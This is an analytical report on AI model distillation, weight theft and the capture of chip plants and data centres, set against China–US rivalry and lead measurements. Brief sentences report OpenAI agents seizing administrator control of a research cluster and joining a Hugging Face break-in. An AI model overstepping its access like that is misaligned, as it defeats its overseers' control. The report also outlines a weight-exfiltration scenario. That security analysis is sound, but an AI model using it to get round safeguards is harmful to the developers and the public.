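China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates the full statement, in which the ministry called distillation a common and neutral method, accused Washington of protecting a monopoly, and said American developers distil Chinese models too. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. American developers also learn from one another's models. Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

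The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American complaint is mostly about how the companies got access. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone may download and query them, whereas the operators who queried Claude used false accounts to break its owner's terms. But the legitimacy of the copying makes little difference to the balance between the two countries.

### What the United States has done about it

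The United States has so far relied more on warnings and technical defences than on penalties. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to theft. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions on them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had added no Chinese developer to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, but for helping to modernise China's military.

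Anthropic has made its models harder to distil by preventing customers from editing earlier turns in a conversation, which distillers had done to draw out the models' reasoning. The September advisory also suggested giving suspected distillers altered answers without telling them. This could spoil a rival's training data, but customers who were wrongly suspected would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

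Lambert thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop while companies sell access to their best models, and that restricting chips is much easier. The US government later moved towards restricting chips. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has covered overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

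Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese developers' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China went slightly further and found that much of China's apparent progress depended on extracted capabilities. Moonshot denies that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design.

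Based on Anthropic's first report, Lambert roughly estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a substantial amount compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens of example answers used at the comparable stage to train Olmo 3, an open model he helped to build. At the same length per exchange, the Alibaba campaign would have produced about 290 to 720 billion tokens. Lambert expected the data to improve Moonshot's and MiniMax's models but did not consider it crucial to their abilities, partly because it is hard to use well. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse.

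He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. The September advisory weakens that conclusion. It describes DeepSeek drawing on 12 American models, only four of them versions of Claude, and Anthropic could count only the requests that reached its own product.

The Zyphra researcher argues that Chinese companies distil American models mainly because it is cheaper than paying experts to write out solutions, as American developers do. China has plenty of experts who could do this work. DeepSeek also showed in its original paper on R1, its 2025 reasoning model, that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without starting from examples of reasoning. The result was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

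Everyone in this dispute has something at stake. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and has long supported export controls, the accused companies have reason to deny the accusations, and Zyphra itself distils other companies' models. The number of exchanges shows how much data a developer collected, but not how much that data improved its model. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the data, which only the developer can do. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain.

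Most likely, distillation saves followers time and money on particular skills, such as writing code and using software tools, but does not account for most of what their models can do. Even the White House conceded in its memo that the copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would be a "temporary setback" for some Chinese developers, and would hurt the independent ones more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

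### Stealing the weights

A thief who gets the weights immediately has all the model's abilities, including any that nobody thought to ask about. The owner cannot cut off the thief's access, alter the stolen copy's answers or see what it is doing. The thief can train away its safeguards and search it for weaknesses that also affect the original. Having the weights also makes true distillation possible, because whoever runs a model can see all of its output probabilities.

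In October 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for details of every known attempt by China or other hostile parties to access their models' weights. He warned that China could wipe out America's lead in AI with one click if it stole an advanced model. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story by Alper, contrasts the many reports of distillation with the few known cases of stolen weights.

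The best-known leaks did not involve the best models of their time. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. In January 2026 a jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. The files included no model weights. Ding had pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned it into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

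*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, set out five levels of protection based on which attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Roughly what the attacker can spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
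| 4 | A leading state's hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. In May 2025, Anthropic claimed security close to level 3. It said its new security standard should stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company.

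One of Anthropic's measures limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because a model's answers contain far less data than the model itself. A data centre that produces a million tokens a second sends out only about four megabytes of text a second. If its outgoing connection were capped at that rate, a thief would need about a week to copy out a 2.5-terabyte model, even using the whole connection and leaving customers without answers.

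Outsiders know little about how well any of this works today. In April 2026 senators wrote to nine companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and whether the companies believed they could robustly secure those weights. Khanna was still asking about the companies' defences six months later. By then, OpenAI's own agents had taken full administrator control of one of its research clusters, which is a poor sign for its defences against a state with a thousand hackers and an insider.

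The small number of known thefts is not very reassuring either, because a careful thief may leave no trace, and a state that has found a way in may prefer to wait until there is a better model to steal.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, Chinese intelligence officers face this choice. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, reaches RAND's security level 3 by the middle of 2026. The officers believe they can steal its model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one and risk being shut out.

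In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese government waits until February 2027, when it learns how capable OpenBrain's new model, Agent-2, has become, and then orders its theft. An insider with administrator credentials, who may be willing, coerced or deceived, gives the attackers control of servers running the model. The weights are encrypted, but the key is on the same machines. The attackers also use the insider's permissions to loosen the limits on outgoing data. They copy about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers at the same time and have the whole model in less than two hours. An older OpenBrain model that monitors network traffic detects the unusual transfer and raises the alarm, but too late to stop the theft.

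The American president then approves cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has moved many of its chips to a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. DeepCent still has to get Agent-2 running efficiently on its own hardware before the model can speed up its research. Within about a month, OpenBrain has a better model, Agent-3.

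The method is plausible because each step relies on something attackers already do, such as misusing an administrator's account. The story's assumptions about research speed are far more doubtful. The story also has the weaker side, China, stealing from the leader, OpenBrain. The theft makes China more capable, shortens OpenBrain's lead and makes a conflict more likely.

### Who gains from copying

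The distillation campaigns also transfer skills from the companies with the best models to companies that are behind. This narrows the leads that, according to the capture argument, should grow.

AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes Bessent's claim in September that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. A developer that only distilled would tend to stay behind, but Chinese developers also do their own research. Lambert gives an example of a model overtaking the one it learned from. For a time Anthropic's best available model was a version of Claude Sonnet, its medium-sized model, which he thinks had learned much of its skill from unfinished versions of the larger Claude Opus. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that a distilled Chinese model will overtake the best American ones.

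Kokotajlo argues that spies will have nobody left to recruit once AI does the research. That applies better to secrets and weights than to distillation, which does not depend on insiders. MiniMax switched to a new model within a day, and according to the September advisory, some operations changed routes automatically when a company blocked one. AI could probably run a distillation campaign with very little human help.

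A leader can prevent distillation of its best model by not selling access to it. OpenAI, for example, had no plans to release the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in, so no customer could have distilled it. But withholding its best model means giving up the income from it, and rivals can still learn from the older models the leader sells. If research is moving very fast, though, a six-month-old model may be nearly useless for catching up.

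How long a stolen model helps depends on how fast the thief can do research with it. Suppose that a follower steals the leader's newest model and draws level. If it then does research at a fraction r of the leader's speed, after t months it is behind by

(1 − r) × t

months of the leader's work. At half the leader's speed, it falls six months behind again after a year. At a fifth of the speed, it takes only seven and a half months. If AI made both sides' research ten times faster, a follower working at half the leader's speed would lose that much ground in about five weeks. This supports Kokotajlo's view that a single theft would not hold back a leader for long during an intelligence explosion. It also means that a follower would benefit most from a theft just before the leader used its advantage, when both sides would have most reason to fear one.

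### What a copy leaves out

Compute is the main thing a copy lacks. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, put 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power in the United States and 14% in China. If both countries ran the same model on the same share of their chips, the United States could run about five copies for every Chinese one. Those copies could do research, look for software flaws or serve customers. Lambert sees distillation as partly a way around this shortage, since a developer that cannot buy enough chips can pay to use an American company's chips through its model.

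Copying a model also doesn't give the copier the next version. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that measures against distillation would soon slow the updates that some Chinese developers make between major releases. He expected the limits on renting chips abroad to have a major effect on the long training runs for the major releases. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between these releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power. That person's company would like the limits lifted, but the prediction is consistent with what happened to DeepSeek. According to Uren, DeepSeek's V4 model came out late after the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips, then went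 back to Nvidia's.

A thief who takes only a model's weights doesn't get the people who made it, the training data, the records of failed experiments or what the company has learned from customers' use of the model. The thief can work out some of this from the weights and can hire people who know more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that good researchers tend to go where the compute is. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, and that most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

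## Can factories, chip plants and data centres be captured and kept working?

A state that captured a rival's data centres would gain computing power, which stealing an AI model doesn't provide. If it captured chip plants, it might also be able to make more chips. But both would need people to keep them running. Scholars have long argued about whether conquering an industrial economy benefits the conqueror, and most of their evidence comes from the two world wars.

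### What conquerors have extracted

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied five occupations:

- Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–18
- France and Belgium in the German Ruhr and Rhineland, 1923–24
- Japan in its Asian empire, 1910–45
- Germany in Western Europe, 1940–44
- the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe, 1945–89

Liberman found that a ruthless occupier could suppress the nationalist resistance that earlier writers had assumed would make a modern country worthless to an invader. He even thought modern societies might be easier to exploit, since people who do not grow their own food must work or starve, and better technology helps the police as well as the resistance. Germany gained little from Belgium in the First World War, and France gained little from the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, because in his view neither was ruthless enough.

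German-occupied France shows how much an occupier can take. Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for the supposed costs of occupation and set an exchange rate that overvalued the German currency by at least half. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) calculates the payments as a share of French GDP.

| Year | Payments to Germany as a share of French GDP |
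|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 27.9% |

Official GDP leaves out the black market, so the true shares were somewhat lower, but the payments also exclude what German troops seized. Liberman found that Germany extracted income at even higher rates from the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway. According to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War*, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and foreign funds paid for about a quarter to a third of Germany's war. Occhino and his coauthors concluded that France probably shows the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact" (quoted in the Wilson Quarterly, 2008).

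Germany achieved this mostly by leaving French officials, managers and workers in their jobs and making them pay, so it didn't have to learn how to run French factories. But the French economy shrank rapidly under the burden. The capture argument requires seized industry to grow, or at least to maintain its output for years, but Germany was using up what it had taken.

Liberman estimated that a conquered economy is worth about half as much to its ruler as that of a committed ally. His estimate excludes the cost of the war and other countries' responses to it. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a hostile review by the historian Alex Danchev, objects that this omission makes the answer an accountant's trick, because Germany and Japan provoked coalitions that destroyed them. Liberman had acknowledged those costs. For a dominant AI power, the criticism matters only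 if other countries can still unite against it in time.

In *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, the political scientist Stephen Brooks (1999) criticises Liberman's choice of cases, because a study of successful occupations tends to leave out countries that resist fiercely. France fell in six weeks and then gave its occupiers relatively little trouble. Britain might have been much harder to exploit, but Germany never conquered it. Brooks also thinks Liberman was wrong about the Soviet empire, the only one of the five cases that lasted long after 1945. He cites an estimate that the Soviet Union's foreign empire cost it up to 3% of its national product in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that going to Eastern Europe.

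### Why modern production might be harder to seize

Brooks accepts that the population of an advanced country might obey a ruthless conqueror, but he argues that conquest would still bring in much less than it once did, because such countries have changed how they produce things. He expanded the argument in his 2005 book *Producing Security*.

A conqueror's guard can see whether assembly-line workers are slacking, but can't tell whether an engineer staring out of the window is stuck, resting or close to a solution. The conqueror therefore has to supervise skilled staff more closely, which tends to reduce innovation. Investors also stop paying for new ideas in a country whose ruler may confiscate the results. These losses build up, so a captured software company might lose much of its value within a few years even if nobody resigned.

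Brooks also argues that few advanced products now come from a single country. An army that seizes a car industry may get only a transmission factory, because the engines come from one foreign country and the suspension from another. It can sell the transmissions, but the carmaker will start looking for a supplier outside the war zone. High-technology firms also develop products jointly with foreign partners, so an invader gets only part of the design. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait's banks in 1990, the money had already been transferred out electronically.

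Brooks reached these conclusions mostly by deduction, and he admits there are hardly any cases to test them on, since nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. Two smaller episodes offer some evidence.

In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared that the owner was moving technology and production to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged most of the company's chips, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending the factory silicon wafers. Each government had legal power over only part of the production line, and neither part was much use without the other. Car factories as far away as Mexico ran short of simple, cheap chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control.

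A captured plant can stand idle even when its captor has the skilled staff to run it. Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Its six reactors are of a Soviet design that Russian engineers know well. All six had stopped generating by that September, and none had restarted by the end of 2025. Fighting repeatedly cut the power lines, and in 2023 the destruction of a dam drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water.

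### The race for German technology in 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies took knowledge, people and machinery from German industry. American and British investigators, many of them on loan from private companies, searched German factories and laboratories, questioned the staff and microfilmed millions of pages. Their governments published the findings and German patents for any firm to use. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States brought over about 1,600 scientists and engineers. On 22 October 1946, Soviet troops woke more than 2,000 German specialists and put them on trains to the Soviet Union, many with their families. The Soviet Union also dismantled factories across its occupation zone and shipped the machinery home.

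Historians disagree about how much this was worth. John Gimbel, in *Science, Technology, and Reparations* (1990), described a vast transfer from German to American industry and thought it plausible that what the United States and Britain took was worth close to $10 billion, roughly 4% of a year's American output at the time. Douglas O'Reagan, in *Taking Nazi Technology* (2019), is much more doubtful. He found that companies often couldn't make a German process work from the reports alone and needed to talk to people who had run it. If so, the market value of the documents is a poor measure of what they added to production.

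Most of the successes involved skilled people. Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred colleagues went to the United States with parts for about a hundred V-2 missiles, and later designed the rocket that launched the first American satellite. France hired much of BMW's jet engine team, which designed the Atar engine that later powered French Mirage fighters. Captive German rocket specialists helped the Soviet Union reproduce the V-2, which it flew in 1948. The Soviet Union kept them away from its own later designs and sent them home in the 1950s, once Soviet engineers had learned what the Germans could teach.

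The optics firm Carl Zeiss was rebuilt in two places after occupying powers removed many of its leading staff and most of its machinery. American troops reached its works in Jena first and moved dozens of its leading managers and scientists west before handing the town over to the Soviet army. Soviet authorities later removed most of the machinery and sent some of the remaining specialists to the Soviet Union. The group in the west started again in Oberkochen with almost no equipment, and their successors there now make the mirrors for ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. The workers who had stayed in Jena also rebuilt their factory.

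Soviet officials noticed that much of the machinery they moved rusted at railway sidings or arrived without the parts and people it needed. From 1946 they turned about 200 large firms in their zone into Soviet-owned companies and left them producing in Germany. Brooks grants that the Soviet Union extracted a great deal from East Germany in those years.

The captors in 1945 had advantages that a future captor might lack. Germany had surrendered completely, so nobody was still bombing the factories, and hungry engineers had good reasons to accept a job from a former enemy. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union already had large industries that could use what they took.

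### Skill that nobody wrote down

The companies that O'Reagan studied lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. An experienced engineer may know that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain why. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the growth of such knowledge has made advanced weapons much harder to copy than they were a century ago.

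Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new big-gun battleships, because any industrial power with enough money could build them once it knew the idea. Aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, while a modern fighter has about 300,000, and the F-35 also has 5.6 million lines of software. The parts can interfere with one another in ways that only testing reveals. Three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made one American stealth aircraft more visible to radar.

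A country copying foreign technology also needs the laboratories, tools and trained people to use foreign knowledge, which Gilli and Gilli call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies obtained information about how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviet Union could not use it because its milling machines did not cut metal accurately enough. Japan had money, excellent industry and decades of cooperation with American arms makers, but its F-2 fighter was no better than the F-16 it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

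Gilli and Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that critics most often object that a country with enough political will can find a way. Mauro Gilli replied that political will does not shorten the years of practice required, and that China had spent over $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and its best ones still exploded in ground tests. The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China was already ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli answer in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably slowly, given that its scientific principles date from the nineteenth century.

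The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that they say little about the arms trade, and that governments would not need treaties against the spread of weapons if technical difficulty were enough to prevent it. For example, in the early 1980s the Soviet Union secretly bought the milling machines it lacked for making submarine propellers from Toshiba, with Norwegian control systems, and American officials believed that its submarines became quieter as a result.

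Events since 2019 have favoured the critics somewhat. China now builds its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers with Chinese engines. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* reports that most Western analysts think Chinese J-10C fighters and PL-15 missiles did well in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, shooting down at least one French-made Rafale. The J-10C is not a stealth aircraft and matches no American design, but a weapon need not be the world's best to win a battle. The need for tacit knowledge slowed China by years or decades but did not stop it.

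A spy has to rebuild a process somewhere else, whereas an occupier starts with the original, working machines and may hold some of the staff. Gilli and Gilli's evidence therefore probably overstates the difficulty of running captured factories, at least where the staff stay and supplies keep arriving.

### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, and China claims Taiwan as its territory. TSMC began producing its newest generation of chips in Taiwan in late 2025, while its plants in Arizona were still making older ones. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed with the United States that Taiwanese technology companies would invest at least $250 billion in the US. This should gradually make the plants in Taiwan less important, but whoever controls them will still strongly influence who gets AI chips for the next few years.

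An invader would have trouble running captured chip plants. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps. If each step leaves 99.99% of the chips undamaged, about 90% still work after 1,000 steps, but at 99.9% only about 37% do. Staff limit the damage by constantly adjusting machines and chemicals, a skill that is hard to write down. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its plants depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and diagnosis.

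The hardest machines to replace are ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the finest patterns. Each has about 100,000 parts and needs frequent maintenance. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML could shut the machines down remotely and had told Dutch officials that it could. This has been done with simpler equipment. CNN reported that a dealer in Melitopol remotely locked tractors and combine harvesters that Russian troops had taken from it in 2022 and sent to Chechnya. A captor might eventually get round such a lock, but it would still run out of spare parts.

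Some Americans want to make sure Taiwan's chip plants are useless to China. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants if China invaded. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States and its allies would never let them fall into Chinese hands. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, said its armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up its facilities. Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, had told legislators in 2022 that destroying the plants was unnecessary, since TSMC could not produce advanced chips without foreign equipment.

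If Chen is right, threatening to destroy the plants adds little to deterrence and gives Taiwanese people a reason to distrust their protectors. The threat may also matter little to Chinese leaders, who want Taiwan mainly for political reasons. Destroying the plants might even strengthen China relative to the United States, because American companies depend on them more than Chinese companies do.

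China's dependence on foreign machines is also falling. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen. It generated the required light but had not yet produced usable chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team's progress supports O'Reagan's view that knowledge moves with people. A captor in the 2030s might therefore be able to maintain Taiwanese machines much better than one could today.

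Advanced chip plants are among the hardest industrial sites to capture in working order. An invader might succeed if it retained most of the Taiwanese engineers and persuaded foreign suppliers to continue supplying the plants, but the suppliers' governments would probably forbid them from doing so.

### What the captor of a data centre would control

A data centre is much easier to keep running than a chip plant because it doesn't have to produce anything physical. Its chips work until they wear out, and technicians can learn to replace servers and maintain pumps much faster than they could learn chipmaking. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been only about 9% of the chips a year.

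What the captor can use depends on how it got in.

| Means of capture | What the captor controls | What the owner can still switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Buildings, chips and on-site power | Passwords, encryption keys, software support, deliveries of parts |
| Law | The same, and often the local staff | Services and keys that it runs from another country |
| Remote access | Programs running on the machines | Everything, including the electricity |

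Remote access gives an attacker the least control. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept their access to Hugging Face only briefly. An army has the opposite problem, since it holds the machines but perhaps not the software. The owner can delete its encryption keys and leave the disks unreadable. That would be a serious loss for a follower that wanted the owner's models, but a leader could install its own better models on the machines.

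The owner could stop a captor from using its chips only by damaging them or by building them to run only with its permission. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected remote controls in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. If that is true, a captured chip will work for anyone with electricity, cooling and ordinary software. Some American legislators want export chips to report their location, which would help an owner find stolen chips but would not turn them off.

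Governments can also seize a data centre by law. A country that hosts an American company's site could order the local staff to keep working and send in police if they refused. The American parent could respond by withdrawing the services it runs from elsewhere. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after European sanctions. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court. Nayara was a customer and had not seized anything, but the case shows how quickly a provider can act from abroad. A host state that had prepared its own software could withstand such a cut-off and keep the chips.

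Captured compute loses value quickly, mainly because everyone else keeps building more. Suppose a captor seizes sites with 20% of the world's AI chips, 9% of those chips fail each year, and the rest of the world's stock doubles every year. After two years, the captured sites would hold about 5% of the total. Even without failures, their share would fall to about 6%. A seizure therefore helps most if the captor can use the extra compute within months, for instance to speed up AI research during an intelligence explosion. The captor would also have to hold the surrounding country, or at least the power supply, for that long, and the owner's allies could destroy the sites.

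### Whether AI could replace the missing workers

Much of Brooks's argument assumes that the value of an advanced economy lies in its people's knowledge and skills, so AI that could do their work would weaken the argument. A captor could bring its own researchers, engineers and managers as software and run thousands of copies instead of relying on the population. The copies would not flee, strike or hide their ideas. The captor would also not need investors if its own AI did the research. Liberman thought that only a ruthless occupier could profit from conquest, because it had to force people to cooperate. With capable AI and robots, an occupier might profit without anyone's cooperation.

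AI might also recover some tacit knowledge. Chip plants record enormous amounts of data from their machines, and a good enough model could infer from these records how experienced staff responded to each problem. The owner needs the records every day, so it would have to wait until a seizure began to delete them, and it may not have time. If the owner's own AI already runs the plant, much of the skill that was once lost when engineers left is in model weights, which an intruder can copy. Automating a factory may therefore make it easier to capture.

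However, AI would have to learn some things by experiment. An advanced wafer takes around three months to pass through a plant, so ten complete rounds of trial and correction, one after another, would take two and a half years. A captor could shorten this by testing single steps and running many variations at once. Human technicians now fit the replacement parts, and the robots of 2026 can't yet take over the maintenance of a chip plant. An AI system acting without human allies would depend on robots for this work from the start.

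The foreign parts are harder still to replace. If the captor's AI and robots could make everything that ASML and its thousands of suppliers make, the captor could build its own chip plant and would have little need to capture one. Building an advanced plant takes about three years today, so a captor whose AI could restart a seized plant in one year would save two years. It would save no time if robots could build a new plant in six months. Captured factories would therefore be most useful to a leader whose AI could run them but could not yet build replacements quickly. Data centres will probably be worth seizing earlier, because they could give a captor useful compute without robots.

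## How large are the leads between AI developers, and are they growing?

The size of a lead partly determines whether the leader could break into a rival's data centres and how much it would gain from them. Analysts measure a lead in time (how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level), in capability (the difference between their test scores today) or in compute.

Measures of a lead in time and in capability can disagree because developers improve their models in jumps. If a follower releases a model today that matches one the leader released three months ago, but the leader released another yesterday that scores seven points higher, the follower is three months behind in time and seven points behind in capability. In 2025, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the most capable models and found average gaps almost exactly this size. At the pace of the past two years, though,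 the best models took about six months to gain seven points.

### The contest for first place

Those points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and expects a model of ability C to score

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score 50%. Epoch chooses the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known results, which lets it compare models that were given different tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

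Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had found that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is worth roughly four months of progress. Yet on 17 November, Epoch reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. OpenAI must have been building its model at the same time as Anthropic, since eight days is too short to make four months of progress, and the apparent lead mostly reflected which company released its model first.

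Google was close too. In late October, its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a separate index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic then regained first place with Fable 5.2. Judging by the models they sell, none of these three companies leads by enough to do much before the others catch up.

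### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of China's lag are really estimates of how far open-weight models lag, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. But Amazon and other American companies also publish weights, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, so Chinese models and open-weight models are not the same group.

Most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind closed models on the day they came out, according to a December 2026 analysis by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights. He used one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index because the firm keeps changing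 the tests in its main one. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days.

After a release, the lag grows by one day each day until the follower publishes something better. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. It scored 337 on Raschka's index, compared with 368 for Fable 5.2.

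Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months in September 2026, close to Epoch's estimate of four. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, used METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete. It found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. A follower that advances partly by imitation would probably slow down as it got closer, so these trends are better evidence of recent catching up than of future progress.

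Other estimates are much longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Nathan Lambert says he thinks open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind. According to 4o4-ai, he also finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores.

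A developer's choice of tests can also make its model look stronger than it is. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but ranked below it on the Artificial Analysis index.

How the gap between open and closed models has changed also depends on the measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, finds that the lag peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and had shrunk to two to three and a half months by 2026. Mozilla's figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* show the difference in scores falling to half a percentage point in August 2024 and almost to zero in February 2025, then widening to 3.3 points. Open models were therefore furthest behind on one measure at about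 the time they were almost level on the other. The two measures use different tests, but both could be right even on the same test, because a model ten months behind would score only slightly lower if the best closed models had gained only a point or two in that time.

Anyone who has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fitted on one server scored ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap was much smaller for customers who rent the best open models online.

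### Compute

The American lead over China is much longer in compute than in capability, where it is a few months. According to the Federal Reserve's October 2025 analysis, the United States had 5.3 times as much high-end AI computing power as China. Epoch estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If both countries' stocks grew at that rate, China would reach the American level of October 2025 about 22 months later.

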